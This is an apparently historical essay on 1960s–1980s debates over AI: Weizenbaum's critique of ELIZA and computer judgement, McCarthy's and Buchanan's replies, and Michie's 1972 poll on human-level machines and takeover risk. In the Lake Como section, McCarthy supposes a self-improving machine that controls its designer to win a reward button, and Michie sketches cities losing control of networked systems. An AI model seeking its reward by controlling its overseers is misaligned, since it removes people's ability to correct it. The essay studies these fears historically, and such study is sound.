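1. The program looks for keywords on the script's list, such as "my" or "mother", and picks the one that the script ranks highest.
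2. It compares the sentence with the patterns that the script gives for that keyword, and cuts the sentence into pieces.
3. It swaps words such as "my" and "your" and fits the pieces into a ready-made reply.
4. If it finds no keyword, it types something vague, or returns to an earlier remark.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a young woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA repeats the statement back to her. Much later she types "Bullies". The script has no rule for that word, so ELIZA produces a question about whether it has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had only stored her earlier sentence and put it into a standard frame, though the question sounds perceptive.

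In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) explained that he had chosen a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can hold a conversation while pretending to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist asks about boats, the patient assumes there is a reason for the question.

The first of three reactions that shocked Weizenbaum came from psychiatrists. Kenneth Colby of Stanford and his colleagues wrote that, with further work, a hospital computer running such a program could treat several hundred patients an hour. They added that it would not replace the human therapist, who would help design and run the system. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths like telephone boxes, where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

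The second was how attached people became to the program. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that even a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

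The third was a belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language, although Weizenbaum had tried to explain in print that no general solution was possible. He thought people were now misreading Winograd's SHRDLU in the same way. He reasoned that if even an educated public could be so wrong about a technology, its decisions about that technology would be wrong too. He therefore began to ask what scientists owe the public when they present their work.

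The evidence for delusion is weaker than Weizenbaum thought. Someone writing a diary also wants to be alone with it and would be furious if a colleague proposed to read it, but doesn't believe the diary is a person. Joshua Lederberg, the Stanford geneticist whose views on self-programming computers Darrach had described in *Life*, asked in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* whether ELIZA's users were confused at all, or found it useful while knowing they were talking to themselves. But Weizenbaum was right that knowing how a program works does not prevent people from responding to it emotionally. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that OpenAI's head of safety described having a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with the voice version of ChatGPT.

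### What his colleagues had said

Weizenbaum called the leading AI researchers the "artificial intelligentsia", a name he credited to the computer consultant Louis Fein. He took much of his evidence against them from their own statements.

Weizenbaum quoted Simon and Newell's 1958 claim that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He replied that their General Problem Solver was general mainly in name, because a person had to prepare each kind of puzzle for it. He objected even more to a passage in Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Simon wrote that an ant's path across a beach looks complicated because the beach is complicated, although the ant is simple, and suggested that the same might be true of human beings. Weizenbaum thought Simon had simply replaced the word "ant" with "human being" and thereby dismissed everything that goes on inside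 a person.

Weizenbaum criticized Minsky but also cited him to support his own argument. In a 1967 essay, Minsky had described large programs that several people extend and patch until none of them understands the whole. Weizenbaum agreed, and thought this had already happened to ordinary computer systems in business and government. Their users could not follow what these systems did, but could no longer manage without them.

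McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody can tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum called even asking the question "a monstrous obscenity". The Attic's *Joe and ELIZA* applies the phrase slightly differently, to the idea of a computer serving as a judge, a therapist or a teacher.

Colby and his colleagues had described a human therapist as "an information processor and decision maker" who follows rules. Weizenbaum asked how psychiatrists who thought of themselves this way must see their patients. He thought that only someone who already regarded treatment as pure technique could see a crude parody of one interviewing technique as the start of real treatment.

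He also quoted a planning paper by the director of a university computing laboratory, whom he did not name. The director wrote that computer-controlled weapons systems were largely responsible for whatever peace there was in the world. Weizenbaum objected to treating systems as responsible for anything, as if nobody had built them or given them orders. The director was almost certainly Fredkin. When McCarthy complained about the missing name, Weizenbaum (1976) answered in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he had promised not to give it. McCarthy then wrote to Fredkin about "your memo". He recalled Fredkin telling him that Weizenbaum had simply announced he would quote it anonymously.

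### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum held that computers can make decisions, which in his sense follow from rules and facts, but not choices, which depend on what someone values. The encyclopedia article *Joseph Weizenbaum* adds that whoever hands a decision to a computer has already made a choice, and that this choice affects the people subject to that decision.

For example, suppose a program estimates the chance that a prisoner will commit another crime and recommends release if it is below 20 per cent. The program decides each case, but somebody had to choose 20 per cent rather than 10 or 40, which meant weighing a prisoner's freedom against other people's safety. Data about prisoners cannot settle how much weight to give freedom and how much to give safety. If officials later say that the computer refused parole, they are hiding their own choice.

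Weizenbaum illustrated the difference with SHRDLU's explanations of why it had moved a block. Each explanation referred to an earlier step, except the last, which was that the user had told it to. He thought the explanation of a human act could end instead with "because I chose to".

One objection to Weizenbaum's distinction is that human choices have causes too. If Minsky was right that the brain is a computer made of meat, a person's "because I chose to" is also the end of a long computation. Weizenbaum conceded that every human act might involve a chain of calculations, which makes the distinction seem rather weak as a theory of the mind. It is stronger as a point about responsibility. People can demand reasons from officials, blame them and remove them from office, whether or not brains compute. A program cannot take on that accountability merely by producing better answers.

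### An alien intelligence

Weizenbaum next argued that what people know and understand comes from having human bodies, growing up among other people, and needing food, touch and affection. A computer would have a different history even if it could learn from experience. He saw "no way to put a bound" on how intelligent it might become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs.

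Weizenbaum's example was a sentence that the AI researcher Roger Schank's methods could analyse: "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" He found it hard to see how such a program could ever recognise a shy young man's desperate longing for love in these words, but said explicitly that he had not proved it impossible. His caution was prudent, because language models such as ChatGPT can readily suggest this reading. That does not settle whether they understand longing as a lonely person does, which mattered more to Weizenbaum.

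Lederberg, who disliked much of the book, accepted this argument. He agreed that compassion and judgement require a lifetime of being human, "of having shared love", and that many realms would therefore remain uniquely human. But the argument proves less than either man supposed. Weizenbaum noted that people from different cultures are partly alien to one another. A judge who has never been poor, or never had children, still passes sentence on people who are poor or have children. If such differences disqualified judges, few people could be tried. The lack of a shared life is a reason for caution, and a much stronger one with a machine, but it can't rule out every use of machines in human affairs.

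### What computers ought not to do

Weizenbaum wanted his case to hold regardless of what machines could do. In the preface he made two main arguments, that people and machines are different and that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can. He criticised the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for discussing only the technical limits of computers. Even if computers could imitate people in every respect, he wrote, it would still be urgent to ask what place they should have.

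Weizenbaum thought that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict in court or the correct psychiatric judgement, but on grounds that no human being should accept. If the machine that *Life* predicted had been built by 1978, he would have been wrong about the technology, but he would still have objected to letting it judge or treat people.

The book's last chapter describes projects that researchers should refuse or approach with great caution. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, quotes the main criteria. Weizenbaum opposed projects that he considered an attack on life itself, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and projects that put a computer in a role that requires "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He also opposed projects with side effects that nobody could fully foresee or reverse.

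Speech recognition belonged to the last group. Weizenbaum wrote that its chief sponsor, ARPA, saw it as a step towards a fully automated battlefield. He also expected governments to use it to listen to conversations. In his reply to McCarthy he cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting nearly all non-telephone messages leaving the United States and sorting them by computer. He thought the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet recognise speech.

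### How the idea does harm before the machine exists

Weizenbaum blamed much of this on what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason. Instrumental reason means finding the best means to an end without asking whether the end is good. As Berry (2023) explains the idea in *The Limits of Computation*, once people confuse calculation with rational thinking, whatever they cannot reduce to a number starts to look like an illusion.

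The University of St Andrews computing lecture *Computer Power and Human Reason* uses an example from Weizenbaum's book about the Vietnam War. A group of scientists wanted to stop the American bombing but doubted that a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested an alternative that included the widespread use of landmines. They had found a technical answer to what Weizenbaum considered a moral question.

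He thought the same way of thinking affected how people treated each other. In his reply to McCarthy, he described surgeons who, after years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He accepted that surgeons need some distance to use a scalpel, but he feared that computer therapy would push patients into seeing themselves as objects. A patient and a psychiatrist who believed that a person was a kind of information processor would be enough to cause this harm, even without an intelligent machine.

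Lederberg attacked this part of the book. He pointed out that the worst tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, had believed in a special life force and claimed a larger share of it for their own people. He thought that those who study the mechanism of life are too impressed by its complexity to fight holy wars. This is a good answer to the claim that a mechanical view of people leads to mass murder, but Lederberg left out the Soviet Union, where the official philosophy was materialist and Stalin's government killed millions. Weizenbaum had opened his introduction with Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Soviet theoretician, telling the chemist Michael Polanyi that science for its own sake would disappear under socialism. Tyrants have held both views of human nature, so neither man's examples show that either view causes tyranny. Weizenbaum's claim about doctors and patients is more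 modest and more believable, but he supported it with anecdotes.

### McCarthy's review

McCarthy titled his review of the book "An Unreasonable Book". He found it "moralistic and incoherent", and he feared that officials or political movements could use its vague condemnations to suppress research. He associated the book with the New Left, the radical movement of the 1960s, and suggested that it grew out of a struggle over academic appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum called the suggestion about MIT "bizarre and absurd", and compared the association with the New Left to the old habit of calling opponents communists. He was right that neither claim had any bearing on whether his arguments were sound.

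Weizenbaum also pointed out that McCarthy had misreported him. McCarthy had said he argued that researchers should give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years. The book says almost the opposite, that it would be wrong to call something impossible merely because nobody yet knows how to do it. McCarthy had also listed, as the book's first main point, that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In reply, Weizenbaum cited his sentence about finding no limit to a computer's intelligence. He wrote that McCarthy was so preoccupied with power that he could not imagine a discussion of reason being about anything else.

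Their disagreement over psychotherapy was more substantial. McCarthy thought that a computer therapist would be moral if it cured people, although he doubted that computer science was capable of it. He compared Weizenbaum's objection to earlier religious objections to dissecting corpses. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. But people reject lobotomy because they can see the damage to patients. Weizenbaum's comparison needed similar evidence about people who had used a computer therapist, and in 1976 there was almost none. He wrote only that he feared such treatment would "necessarily" make patients see themselves as objects.

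Lederberg's position is easier to defend than either. He was sceptical of computer therapy, but thought researchers should test whether it helped. He compared the therapy to reading a book, since the patient does most of the work in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because a book doesn't appear to listen, so a fair test would have to examine both whether patients feel better and what they come to believe about the machine and themselves.

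McCarthy stood by his question about judges, provided that "tell" meant "eventually tell". This does not answer Weizenbaum, because Weizenbaum was willing to suppose that a computer might know enough to reach the right verdict and still denied that it should be the judge.

### Vagueness, courage and reasons

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote the most careful of the replies. He reduced the book to a short argument:

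1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems.
3. Therefore it is wrong to make computers deal with human affairs.

Buchanan noted that the first step is more complicated than it looks, because people sometimes want to be anonymous, as when they vote. The two premises also don't establish the conclusion on their own, since a doctor can use a thermometer, which understands nothing, without treating the patient as less than a person. Whether the patient is treated as a person depends on who makes the judgement and who is responsible for it.

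Buchanan accepted that managers and doctors had handed some of their responsibility to technology. He proposed building programs that could show their reasoning and limits, so that a competent person could overrule them. He was helping to build one such program, MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and could list the rules behind its advice. This approach addresses one of Weizenbaum's worries, about programs that nobody understands, but not the problem of a tired or frightened official who finds it safer to agree with the program than to overrule it.

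Buchanan's complaint about vagueness is the most damaging objection to the book. Almost any research worth doing has side effects that nobody can foresee, so a rule against them would forbid nearly all of it. Weizenbaum limited the rule to effects that were also irreversible, but that hardly narrows it, since nobody can undo an invention like the telephone. He said he was offering his own criteria and asking others to find the courage to follow their inner voice. Buchanan answered that people cannot know what another person's conscience says and need not feel safer because that person has consulted it.

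McCarthy had found something menacing in a related remark of Weizenbaum's, that people who know who they are "do not need to ask what they should do", and thought it would take a priesthood to apply it. Weizenbaum replied that he meant the reverse, since the remark implied that nobody needs moral experts. Both had a point. Weizenbaum was not asking for censors, but if two scientists consult their consciences and disagree, someone has to decide whether the work goes ahead, and he gave no method for doing so.

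He also wrote that the obligation to protect life should be reason enough to stop some research, and asked why anyone should have to explain it. Buchanan called this anti-rational, and he was right. If scientists give no reasons for abandoning a project, voters and legislators cannot judge whether they were wise or squeamish. Weizenbaum never published an answer to Buchanan. In an email that September, Weizenbaum (1976) called the review deep and said he would not find the time to reply properly.

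The charge of unfairness is partly true. Lederberg accused Weizenbaum of "bludgeoning" colleagues with 20-year-old quotations. Those from Simon and Newell were that old, but McCarthy's question and the planning paper dated from the 1970s. Weizenbaum denied that he thought his targets were bad people, a term he reserved for the likes of Hitler and Himmler. He said that some of them were often wrong and sometimes behaved irresponsibly, especially when they addressed the public, and that many people in AI agreed with him.

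Lederberg himself came close to sharing Weizenbaum's main fear. In March, Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, sent McCarthy the first version of his review, in which he wrote that people who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may follow. In a later message, Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, recalled changing one sentence, probably this one, after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended meaning. In the new sentence, Lederberg warned that people who lazily delegate moral decisions to machines could "once again ignite the holocaust".

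McCorduck discussed the dispute in a chapter of *Machines Who Think* called "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?" Speaking for women and minorities, she said that she would rather take her chances with an impartial computer. This is a serious reply, because Weizenbaum tended to compare the machine with a wise and humane judge, and many defendants do not get such a judge. But a program is impartial only if the people who write its rules and supply its data are, and the prejudice of some judges is also a reason to appoint better ones.

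Later readers have made some of the same complaints as early readers. The historian Sarasin (2022) finds the book backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory. In 1976, Weizenbaum had denied wanting to return to a time before technology and said no such time had existed. He wanted people to consider what they lost through technology.

### The geriatric robot

Weizenbaum published another attack in October 1983, when he reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books. In the book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck urged the United States to match a Japanese plan for intelligent computers. Weizenbaum again quoted Simon and Newell's 1958 claim and called the ambition "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago".

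Most of the essay was about the world the two authors seemed to want. They described a robot that would bathe and feed old people and never tire of their stories. Weizenbaum objected that someone would have to program it to lie, since it would neither understand the stories nor enjoy them. He called the general prospect a Faustian bargain, in which people get goods and entertainment but give up the right and responsibility to determine their own values. He wrote that when schoolchildren prefer a computer to a teacher, adults should first ask what has gone wrong with the teaching.

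He also told students that most AI research would end up in weapons, whatever their laboratories called it. As evidence, he could quote his opponents, who had promised "compelling reasons" besides defence for an American project. He could find none in the 40 pages that followed.

The essay's opening was much less fair. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had warned that intellectuals who ignored the computer would end up in a "quaint museum", and Weizenbaum remarked that Goebbels might have said this if one replaced the computer with National Socialism. In a published exchange with Weizenbaum that December, Feigenbaum and McCorduck suggested substituting "reading and writing". Their point was sound, because a warning not to be left behind can be true or false, and it does not become sinister just because a Nazi could have used the same sentence.

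They also said that the robot was an obvious joke. Weizenbaum answered that someone could and would build it, and that it fitted naturally into the rest of their book. If it was a joke, he could not use it as evidence of what his colleagues wanted, but his question about whether a machine should pretend to care for a lonely person did not depend on their intentions.

### Inadequate machines and superior ones

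Weizenbaum and Minsky agreed that people were becoming dependent on programs they did not understand. Minsky feared in *Life* that people might never regain control from machines much cleverer than themselves, while Weizenbaum feared that people would hand their judgement to machines unfit to exercise it. *Judging Computation* quotes him as saying in 1985 that people would increasingly turn to computers to solve "inherently human problems", such as social and political ones.

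The two fears call for different remedies. If researchers built a machine that always did what people wanted, Minsky's main objection to putting it in charge of essential systems would disappear, but Weizenbaum would still not want it to sentence criminals or comfort the dying. Weizenbaum praised programs that helped mathematicians and chemists, so he would have little reason to complain about a brilliant machine that did nothing except prove theorems. Minsky might still worry about what such a machine would do once it learned to improve itself.

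Weizenbaum's fear also did not depend on a forecast. Officials can avoid responsibility by deferring to a program whether it works well or badly, and by his account they were already doing so in 1976. No predicted date could pass and prove him wrong, which also makes his claim harder to test. Testing it would require studies of courts, hospitals and offices before and after they began to use computers, and he offered none.

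One danger can still lead to the other. In Darrach's account of how people might lose control, they first hand over tasks one by one because the machine is cheaper or faster. Officials who had spent years accepting the output of programs they could not understand would struggle to notice when a much cleverer one began to pursue aims of its own.

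## How many AI researchers shared these expectations

Darrach wrote in *Life* that everyone in AI he had asked expected a machine as intelligent as a person, and Weizenbaum wrote that many people in AI agreed with him, but neither gave a number. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the only known poll of the decade that asked about both human-level machines and a machine takeover. About a quarter of the computer scientists polled expected human-level machines within 20 years, but about half of those who answered the takeover question thought the risk was more than negligible.

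### Michie's poll

In June 1972 Michie tried out a questionnaire on colleagues at a small meeting on Lake Como in Italy, as Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found in the archives. The same year he put the questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Three of the questions matter here:

- When would computing systems show intelligence at the level of an adult human? The scale ran from 5 to 50 years.
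- Would success enhance human intellectual and cultural life, make it wither, or leave it unaffected?
- How great was the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines?

Michie printed the answers about dates as a graph. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, put them in a table, from which Muehlhauser took these percentages:

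| Human-level machines expected | Latest year, counting from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 1992 | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 2022 | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | None | 42% |

The median answer was 50 years. The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Michie gives the number of computer scientists as 67, but *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) counts 63 respondents. Perhaps four people left this question blank, but their answers could have changed each share by only about four percentage points. The coarse scale is a bigger problem, because respondents apparently had only five answers to choose from, and someone who expected 35 years of work may have ticked 50.

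One collection of old forecasts listed the table in Firschein and colleagues as a second survey. Grace concluded that it was an accidental duplicate of Michie's survey, so the evidence about dates comes from one poll, not two.

According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. So very few people can have chosen 5 or 10 years, the answers closest to the three-to-eight-year forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky. Even the researchers who told Darrach "15 years" were more optimistic than about three quarters of the people in the poll, unless opinion had changed a great deal since 1970.

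I. J. Good was also more cautious than *Life*. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser reports both dates and also repeats a recollection by the computer designer Danny Hillis. When Hillis first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, it was growing so fast that general intelligence did not seem far off, but a few years later the problems looked harder. A visitor to MIT could have mistaken the mood of one laboratory for the opinion of the whole field.

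The poll probably overstates how confident computer scientists in general were, because people who choose to work in or near AI are more likely than others to believe that it can succeed. The published results also show no separate answer for "never", so anyone who thought the goal impossible had to tick "more than 50 years" or leave the question blank.

### The risk of takeover

Michie reported that about half of those who answered the question about takeover called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". He did not say how many answered. If all 67 people he polled did, about 33 of them took the risk seriously. With only 40 answers, the number would be about 20, or 30 per cent of those polled.

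The question was also vague. It had no option between "negligible" and "substantial", so a person who put the chance at one in twenty could reasonably have picked either. "Ultimate" could mean in 50 years or in 500. "Takeover" might mean that machines seize power or that people slowly hand it to them.

Still, the result suggests that more than a few showmen worried about machines taking control. About half the sample took the risk seriously, while only 27 per cent expected human-level machines before 1992. If everyone answered both questions, at least 23 per cent took the risk seriously without expecting such machines by then.

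*Life* therefore misled its readers more about how soon the machines would come than about whether researchers thought them dangerous. It also gave a poor idea of who the sceptics were. Darrach wrote that most of those who dismissed talk of computer autonomy were hardware engineers, but about half of the respondents to Michie's poll, who worked in or close to AI, thought the risk negligible.

Most respondents also expected success to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. This view is compatible with thinking the risk of takeover substantial, and some respondents probably held both.

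### The meeting on Lake Como

The meeting where Michie first used his questionnaire is the best guide to what researchers meant by takeover. The Rockefeller Foundation held it at its conference centre, the Villa Serbelloni. The ten men who took part included Michie, McCarthy, researchers from IBM and Xerox, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a Bank of Scotland director whom Michie had invited as a layman.

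Powell found a list of the risks they discussed. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could not understand complex systems. Networks that ran cities might disregard human values. "Political megalomaniacs" might use intelligent machines, and so might democratic majorities that wanted to watch and coerce others. Countries might compete ruthlessly to develop the technology. The group also discussed people merging with computers into "mixed societies", but could not agree on whether that would be good or bad.

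Michie explained in *Nature* how the danger in cities could arise:

1. Engineers computerise telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks, hospitals and schools by ordinary methods, and connect the separate networks.
2. They then add the ability to plan and take decisions, using methods developed for robots in space or under the sea.
3. City dwellers come to depend on systems that nobody can fully understand or control.

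Darrach had described much the same process in *Life*. Michie suggested that people could audit programs, write other programs to help them understand complex systems, and build programs that teach their users. These remedies would help when a system is hard to follow, but they would do less for a city that fully understands its computers and can no longer manage without them.

McCarthy had doubted the meeting was worth holding, but he attended. He thought machines could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, and in April 1972 he estimated that this would take anywhere from five to five hundred years. The earliest such range Muehlhauser found came five years later, so McCarthy's estimate makes it slightly more believable that Minsky thought in similar terms around 1970, as he later remembered.

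McCarthy expected people to keep control, because giving a machine human motives would take deliberate effort, and building one that told people how to reach their own goals would be easier and better. He made an exception for machines that improved themselves in ways nobody understood. If such a machine were meant to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might prove easier than pleasing him. McCarthy thought existing attempts were too primitive to be dangerous.

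McCarthy was equally calm in a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that people could prevent AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, even in a war. He thought the main danger was AI's "successful use by the bad guys". He saw little to be done yet, because any method of keeping AI under control should rest on a better understanding of intelligence.

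McCarthy was right that safety methods depend on knowing how the machine works. But the claim that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine is only a reason not to build one on purpose. A government that fears a rival may use a machine before checking whether it can be controlled, and Minsky had described that kind of pressure in *Life*. McCarthy also hoped that AI would help people foresee the results of different policies, but its advice would be useful only if they already had reason to trust the machine.

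The ten men signed a joint conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they made no commitments. Powell calls the excuse that it was too early disingenuous, because they had just spent days speculating in detail. She suspects that concern about funding also played a part. Michie had first planned to discuss threats, but benefits were added to the agenda while Lighthill's critical report on British AI was forthcoming. This timing is consistent with her suspicion, but it does not prove that funding was Michie's motive.

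Michie tried to continue, asking for £4,000 to study the subject for two years even though Balfour warned him that the others showed little support. He also tried to arrange further meetings in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed, partly for lack of money and partly because he had trouble finding participants. Evidently, many of his colleagues who rated the danger "substantial" on a form did not think they needed to work on it.

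### Forty-one experts on future products

The second survey of the period covered nearer-term, more practical matters. *Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974) described it for members of an engineering society. The four researchers, from Lockheed and SRI, drew up 21 imaginary products and asked a workshop of engineers to advise an imaginary company on which to sell. They also questioned 41 AI experts over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which each expert answers anonymously, sees a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own.

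Some of the products, with the dates when prototypes were expected, were:

| Product | Prototype | Possible effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Governments might monitor individuals |
| Factory robot with sight and skilled hands | About 1980 | Production workers might lose their jobs |
| Automatic medical diagnosis | About 1980 | The role of doctors would probably change |
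| Tutor that adapts its lessons to each student | Early 1980s | None listed |
| System that draws conclusions from a stream of data | Early 1980s | Governments might monitor citizens or use it to guide policy |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | Mid-1980s | Secretaries might lose their jobs |

The predicted dates are bold. The tutor, for example, was supposed to nearly match a human teacher within about ten years, while most people in Michie's poll expected human-level machines to take more than 20. The two forecasts are compatible if the tutor knows only one subject and a prototype doesn't have to work very well. Firschein and colleagues wrote in 1973 that machines were "still remote" from the complexity of human thought, so they were optimistic about products but did not expect general intelligence soon.

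The workshop's participants also thought that a machine using an animal's brain and eyes was feasible and likely within 15 years. Weizenbaum condemned such projects two years later.

The magazine warned under the headline that "automatic thinkers may 'control' our future", but the article is much tamer. Firschein and colleagues mention lost jobs, decisions made by fewer people, less contact between people, and complete dependence on machines for tasks such as economic forecasting. They point out that some mobile robots were already fast and strong enough to injure someone, and propose a review board like those in medicine. They do not discuss machines escaping human control and ruling people.

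This survey can't show how many experts feared a takeover, because the published account reports no such question. It has other weaknesses too. The three rounds took the experts about five hours, and some who disliked the method answered half-heartedly. The experts also rated their own expertise, and most ratings ended up in the middle because real experts tended to be more modest than beginners. The researchers chose the products, so the experts were estimating dates for inventions that the researchers already thought plausible.

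### Shaw, Simon and Dreyfus

J. C. Shaw, a founder of the field who had written some of the first AI programs with Newell and Simon in the 1950s, told McCorduck that he had never seen AI as the threat portrayed in science fiction. He gave her no argument for this view.

Simon's argument was mainly economic. In a 1960 passage that Muehlhauser quotes at length, he predicted that people would keep some kinds of problem-solving, face-to-face services, and work in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment. In his 1977 *Science* article, *What Computers Mean for Man and Society*, he still did not expect computers to cause mass unemployment. When he discussed control, he meant the power that organisations might gain over people by using computers.

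Simon thought that computers would hurt people's pride more than their prospects. He expected thinking machines to upset anyone whose ethics depended on humans being separate from nature, and he recommended an ethics that treats people as part of nature. Fredkin similarly said that people need not be the best in the universe. But Simon's economic argument covers who does which work, not who makes the decisions. If people drive the diggers while machines plan the economy, people may have lost control even though everyone has a job.

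Hubert Dreyfus denied that machines would get that far. His book *What Computers Can't Do* came out in 1972, the year of Michie's poll. One of its main arguments is that a program that works by explicit rules needs a rule for picking out which facts matter in a given situation. That rule has exceptions, which also depend on the situation, so the program needs another rule to recognise them, and so on without end. According to Dreyfus, people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and are always in some situation that matters to them, and adding more facts to a computer would not give it any of these.

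AI researchers knew well that language and everyday tasks were hard for machines. Michie borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen. If the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", it means the women. Grammar doesn't show which group is meant, so a reader needs to know something about councils, demonstrations and politics. Michie concluded that a program able to understand any text might need to know as much as the text's author. He also thought that a trip to the tobacconist and back was much harder for a machine than guiding a spacecraft to the moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked, whereas a few equations describe everything the spacecraft's computer has to deal with.

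Dreyfus and Michie agreed on much of the evidence but disagreed about whether enough well-organised knowledge could substitute for living a human life. Firschein and colleagues also quote a critic who compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and thinks he has solved part of the problem of getting to the moon, a joke Dreyfus had also made. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who cites a chess program as proof that human-level intelligence is near, but it holds only if playing chess and matching human intelligence are different kinds of problem, which the researchers disputed.

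The regress is a strong argument against programs that need every rule written down, but a much weaker one against machines that learn. Current language models, which learn most of their abilities from examples, handle the councilmen example easily without any firsthand experience of demonstrations.

If Dreyfus had been right, nobody would have needed to fear a machine more intelligent than people. But he saw another danger, close to the one Weizenbaum described four years later. People who took the computer as their model of the mind might begin to behave like one, so the risk was "not the advent of superintelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings". Even if no computer could ever work out whom the councilmen feared, Michie's city dwellers could still become dependent on a network of ordinary computers that no one understood.

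## Warning, provocation or publicity

About half of the computer scientists who answered Michie's question took the risk of a machine takeover seriously, so Minsky and Fredkin were not alone in fearing one. They may have spoken about it in public to warn people, but they may also have enjoyed shocking them or wanted attention and money for their field. Darrach may also have made Minsky's remarks in *Life* more dramatic.

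Each explanation leads one to expect something different in the rest of a man's record:

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Warning | He repeats the danger in signed and technical work, keeps to it when it brings him nothing, and acts on it |
| Provocation | He changes the claim to suit the audience and enjoys the shock |
| Publicity | He stresses whatever helps to raise money and leaves out the rest |
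| The journalist's drama | The alarming parts appear only where a journalist reports them |

A statement can be a warning, a provocation and publicity at once. A researcher who is really afraid of something may also enjoy shocking an audience, and a journalist can exaggerate a real warning. Moravec's statements need a slightly different test because he wanted people to welcome the machines that would succeed them. If he was sincere, he was advocating that outcome rather than warning against it.

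### What money encouraged researchers to say

In his 1978 essay, Moravec, himself an AI researcher, recalled that many early researchers had suspected their computers were much too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. Later, he wrote, the field swept the problem "under the rug" out of wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done about it, and a fear that admitting the problem would make AI look impractical and lead to "reduced funding".

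If he was right, researchers had a financial reason to hide a difficulty, and so to let their sponsors believe in early dates. They had no such reason to talk about losing control. An official may pay for a useful machine if he hears that it is eight years away, but the risk that people might then lose control over it would hardly persuade him. Nor did researchers need to frighten J. C. R. Licklider, ARPA's first head of computing, to get money from him. In 1960, before he took the job, he had described a much friendlier future. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, people set the goals and judge the results, while machines do the routine work.

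Frightening talk could also damage the field's reputation. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore "on the border of crackpottery".

Moravec wanted his colleagues to use bigger computers, so it suited him to say that they had ignored this need out of timidity. But he did not blame everything on money, which makes his account more believable.

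Warning that a rival will develop AI first can help to raise money. In *Life*, Minsky said the Russians were only about three years behind, and Fredkin told McCorduck that they were working on AI "like crazy". A sponsor who believed this might well pay more. Publicity is therefore a better explanation for talk about Soviet machines than for talk about machines that nobody can control.

### Who made the public image of AI

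Historians disagree about how much journalists were to blame for the image of computers as superhuman brains. C. Dianne Martin argued in 1993, using opinion polls and newspaper articles, that reporters created it with misleading metaphors while computer scientists tried to correct them. *Imagining the thinking machine* (Natale and Ballatore, 2020) replies that researchers themselves did much to create the image.

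For *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore went through 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and about 600 from the British *New Scientist*, all from 1950 to 1975, and read about 100 from each magazine closely. Leading researchers wrote some of these articles. The paper identifies three patterns. Writers described machines in words normally used for people or animals. They presented what machines could not yet do as problems that would soon be solved. And they argued constantly with critics, which drew more attention to AI than its supporters could have attracted alone. Natale and Ballatore compare this with parapsychology, which also gained publicity from its skeptics.

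The study makes it hard to see AI researchers simply as victims of the press. Minsky's 1966 article on self-improving programs appeared in one of the two magazines it examines, during the period it covers. But these magazines' readers were largely scientists and engineers, not the general public that read *Life*. Natale and Ballatore study how beliefs spread and deliberately treat true and false beliefs alike, so their method cannot show whether a researcher believed what he wrote. A warning may bring a field publicity even if nobody intended it to.

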